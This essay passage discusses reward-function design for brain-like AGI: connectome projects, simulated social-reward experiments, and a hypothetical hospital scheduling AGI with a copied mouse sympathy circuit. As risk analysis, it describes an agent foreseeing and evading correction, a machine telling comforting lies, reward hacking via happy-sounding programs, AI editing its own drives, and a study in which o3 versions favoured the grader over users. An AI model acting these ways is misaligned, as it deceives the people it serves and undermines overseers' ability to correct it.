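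Byrnes also cares about the order of discovery, because researchers who understood the cortex first could build powerful learning machines before anyone knew how to make them care about people. This is one of his reasons for supporting connectomics, the mapping of every connection between neurons in a brain. A map of the cortex mostly shows what one animal happened to learn, much as the weights of a trained neural network do, but a map of the hypothalamus would show circuits that the genome specifies. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says he needs such data to ground his own hypotheses about social instincts.

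The main advocate of this programme would start with mice, but he would like primate maps and eventually human ones, because he is seriously concerned that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. So he doesn't assume that the same-drives hypothesis is true.

The most detailed plan for the animal maps is IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, which proposes that the US Congress provide $150 million over five years for connectomes of five brains: a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies, while tree shrews are territorial and closer to primates than the other species are. The project would finish the male mouse map at the end of the second year and label its reward circuits in the third.

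These species differ in their social behaviour, but also in almost every other way. If the vole's hypothalamus differs from the mouse's in a thousand connections, researchers will struggle to tell which ones matter for bonding. Adding the montane vole, which is closely related but promiscuous, would make the comparison much more informative. None of the five brains belongs to a primate, so the maps couldn't supply the entries in the last column of the table above.

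*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the first complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Researchers had already mapped females, so they can now look for the wiring behind courtship and aggression by comparing the sexes. For example, one type of neuron has two extra branches in males.

This was the largest brain map by number of neurons as of September 2026. A mouse has about 420 times as many neurons, some 70 million according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Princeton University (2025) reported a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain with more than half a billion connections, but a whole mouse brain is about 500 times that volume. A Google Research project aims to map 2–3% of a mouse brain, as part of an American government programme. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter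 of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes the programme's goal as a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain.

Neither of these mouse maps will help much with drives, because both cover parts of the Learning Subsystem. The cubic millimetre comes from the visual cortex, and Google's project covers the region around the hippocampus, which stores memories.

Checking is the main expense in mapping a brain. Computers trace each neuron through the images, but they often split one neuron in two or merge two into one, and people have to correct the mistakes. E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, describes a study in which tracing about 1,500 mouse neurons took over a million manual corrections, or more than 650 per neuron. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would need over 45 billion corrections, which E11 Bio estimates would cost tens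 of billions of dollars.

IFP expects new methods to cut this roughly a thousandfold, to about $30 million per brain. One method gives neighbouring neurons different combinations of proteins, which a computer can read like barcodes to tell the neurons apart. E11 Bio (2024) has tried its version on part of a mouse hippocampus. The estimate may be optimistic, since one of the two people behind the proposal runs E11 Bio and the other co-founded the organisation that set up E11 Bio. Cheaper equipment may help too. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, wants to make the technology available across biology.

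A connectome would supply the gates and some of the triggers in a specification, because those depend on which cells connect to which. It would provide much less information about strengths and learning rates, which also depend on receptors and on hormones that travel between cells without synapses. IFP's plan to also label cell types and the main chemical messengers would help, but researchers would still have to switch circuits on and off in living animals to find out what they do, as Liu and colleagues did with the mouse neurons that respond to isolation.

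### Social rewards in simulated agents

In a simulation, a researcher can keep the reward the same while changing everything else, which nobody can do with an animal. The best-known experiments with social rewards are several years old and use small agents in simple games, but they show clearly what happens with and without a social term in the reward.

Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, put Fehr and Schmidt's formula into the reward function. In one of their games, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. In another, apples grow back only if the players leave some unpicked. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly in both games. Agents that disliked having more than others learned to clean the river. Agents that disliked having less improved results in the second game by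 punishing those that picked too many apples.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2023), McKee and colleagues had both agents and people play the river game, and gave the agents a motive based on how their contributions compared with the group's. When players could recognise one another, both the agents and the people cooperated better, partly by taking turns to clean. Cooperation declined when all the players looked alike.

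Programmers wrote those social terms by hand. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang and colleagues (2019) let them evolve instead. A small neural network calculated the reward that each agent learned from during its lifetime, and that network evolved over generations. Cooperation did not evolve when selection acted on individual performance in randomly mixed groups, but it did when the members of a group shared a reward network and selection acted on the whole group's performance. Selection can therefore produce a useful social reward, but only under suitable conditions, and those conditions may have differed between mice and early humans.

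*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) reports the result closest to the dispute over human motives. Yoshida and Man built agents that had to keep their own energy within a healthy range. Some could also see their partner's state. Others had their own bodily state linked to their partner's, so that the partner's hunger harmed them too. Only the linked agents helped, so giving an agent more information to model about its partner did not produce helping without a change in the reward.

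This result supports Byrnes's argument from sociopaths, but it was close to inevitable, because an agent that gains nothing by feeding its partner has no reason to learn to do so, however well it understands hunger. Defenders of the same-drives hypothesis would say that the simulation left out the important factor, a long childhood in which other people supply food and comfort.

All four experiments also skip the hardest step, because the program gives each agent the relevant facts about the others, such as their rewards, contributions or energy levels, as numbers. A brain has to infer these facts from faces and remarks, then get the result to the hypothalamus. The simulations show that social rewards are useful once an agent has them, but not how to build a social reward that works on learned ideas.

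None of the four tested the same-drives hypothesis by enlarging the agent's world model while holding an animal-like reward fixed. A good test would raise small, medium and large agents in the same simulated society, with rewards only for food, warmth and touch. The researchers would then remove the benefits of kindness and measure how long each agent stayed kind. If the larger agents stayed kind longer, that would strongly support the same-drives hypothesis. The example of the lying agents suggests that larger agents would stop sooner, since a larger model is better at recognising when kindness no longer brings benefits. Adding Byrnes's circuit to half of the agents would show whether it reverses this trend.

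### A rodent sympathy circuit in an agent that understands people

Suppose researchers find Byrnes's sympathy circuit in mice and measure every part of it, and programmers copy it into a brain-like AGI with a human-level world model. The AGI schedules nurses at a hospital. Its reward has one term for filling shifts and another from the copied circuit.

The programmers would first have to decide what the AGI treats as a member of its own species. A literal copy of the mouse's detectors would respond to the smell and touch of mice, so the AGI would care about mice, or about nothing if it had no sense of smell. Byrnes thinks this part is easy to fix because programmers can connect the circuit to any image classifier, even one that would make the AGI find cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

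The human detectors may not be a good model either. The face detector in the human brainstem seems to respond mainly to three dark blobs in an inverted triangle, which teddy bears also have. Byrnes regards misplaced compassion as a very serious problem, as bad as missing compassion. A scheduling machine might exchange a thousand messages with other AI systems for every conversation with a nurse. If those systems write like people, the learned part of the detector could learn to respond to them, and most of the machine's sympathy would go to software. The machine could then increase its reward by running more programs that sound happy.

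Next come the strengths and signs. Suppose that a fast schedule earns 1 for filling every shift but leaves one nurse in distress, with an apparent feeling of −0.8. A slower schedule earns 0.7 and upsets nobody. The circuit multiplies arousal, liking and feeling, and all the numbers are invented:

| Nurse | Arousal | Liking | Value of the fast schedule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 | Slow |
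| A friend, with arousal set too low | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 | Fast |
| A stranger | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 | Fast |
| A stranger, with the starting value of a territorial male mouse | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1 + 0.12 = 1.12 | Fast |
| A friend, with the sign reversed | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 | Fast |

In the second row, a modest error in one number changes the decision. In the last two rows, the nurse's distress makes the fast schedule more attractive, and the machine would accept some unfilled shifts to cause it. Male mice often attack strangers that enter their territory, so faithfully copying the wrong animal could produce the result in the fourth row without any programming mistake. Sympathy that is too strong is also dangerous. The circuit responds to how people seem to feel, so the machine might hide bad news from the nurses or want to sedate them.

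Programmers usually correct such errors by watching what an agent does, switching it off and trying another number. Byrnes argues that this will stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan to avoid it. The numbers would then have to be nearly right before the agent became that capable.

Whether the machine would also care about its reputation depends on which hypothesis is true.

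**If humans have the same drives as mice,** the copied circuit contains everything a machine needs to care about its reputation. The machine would learn that people's pleasure is most rewarding when they are paying attention to the machine, and would come to want their approval. But this hypothesis also gives upbringing and culture a large role. Programmers can design the machine's early training, much as parents shape a childhood, though Byrnes expects that the machine would then keep learning in the real world until its habits suited that world, however it was first trained. Human adults depend on one another's goodwill all their lives, which helps sustain their concern for other people. If a machine depended on nobody, only the circuit would sustain its concern.

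**If humans have the same circuit with different settings,** the programmers have the right design with the wrong numbers. The pupil in the earlier example got an average reward of 0.1 from her teacher's pleasure, and 0.5 when the teacher was attending to her. If a mouse-derived circuit does not respond more strongly when a human makes eye contact, the reward would be 0.1 in both cases. The machine would then give a weight of 0.1 to the nurses' happiness and 0 to their good opinion of it. It would be mildly kind but shameless, and might tell comforting lies because the thought of people finding out would not bother it. The programmers could correct this with measurements from humans, and comparisons with apes would show which settings had changed.

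If humans have a circuit that mice lack, a reward specification derived from mice would omit it, and the consequences would depend on what the circuit does. The worst omission may be the pause in learning that keeps sympathy from fading. A machine without it would look compassionate at first, but each encounter would slightly weaken its response to other people's feelings. With a learning rate of 0.001, its sympathy would halve after about 700 encounters. The machine could therefore pass every laboratory test and still become indifferent during its first months in a hospital.

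### Is the human version safe to copy?

Even a perfect copy of human drives might be a bad idea. Humans envy, bully and take revenge, and many have behaved worse once they had power. One of Byrnes's readers asked what would happen if people were decent mainly because they feared punishment. In that case, a machine with human drives that was too powerful to punish would have little reason to behave well.

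Byrnes thinks programmers could turn down or leave out some drives, such as envy and the desire for status. But he also worries that removing one adult social emotion might spoil the others. In his own circuit, for example, programmers could prevent pleasure in others' suffering by never letting the friend-or-enemy setting fall below zero. But his explanation of why people enforce norms depends on anger at those they see as enemies, so a machine that saw no one as an enemy might be kind but do nothing when one nurse mistreats another.

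Removing the negative values would not be enough to protect strangers either. The machine would choose the slow schedule for a stranger's sake only if its liking for the stranger exceeded 0.75, since 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 equals the 0.3 it gives up. That is nearly as high as its liking for a friend. Few people like all strangers that much, and there is no sign that any mouse does. The programmers would therefore have to choose this number, because they could not derive it from either species.

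Approval Reward is the part of human motivation that people disagree about most. Byrnes thinks it may be one reason why people are not ruthless. Someone who takes pride in honesty gets a small reward while she is being honest, so she doesn't judge every act by its consequences. But the same reward makes people want to impress others, which can lead to deception. Its effects also depend on whose approval is sought. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more. These models are not brain-like, and their reward did not depend on imagining anybody's admiration. Still, the result suggests that an agent trained on approval may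 try to please whoever gives the reward, at the expense of the people it is supposed to serve.

A capable agent may also change its own drives, as an alcoholic does by taking a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. A machine could try to remove its sympathy if it found it inconvenient, or protect it if it was proud of it. The outcome would depend on the balance between its drives, which is the part of the specification that can least be derived from animals.

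A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested a safeguard that doesn't come from animals. The agent could treat its reward as fallible evidence about what is valuable, which would give it a reason to avoid drastic, irreversible steps. But to build such an agent, the programmers would have to specify what the reward is evidence of, and they couldn't learn that from a mouse's drives.
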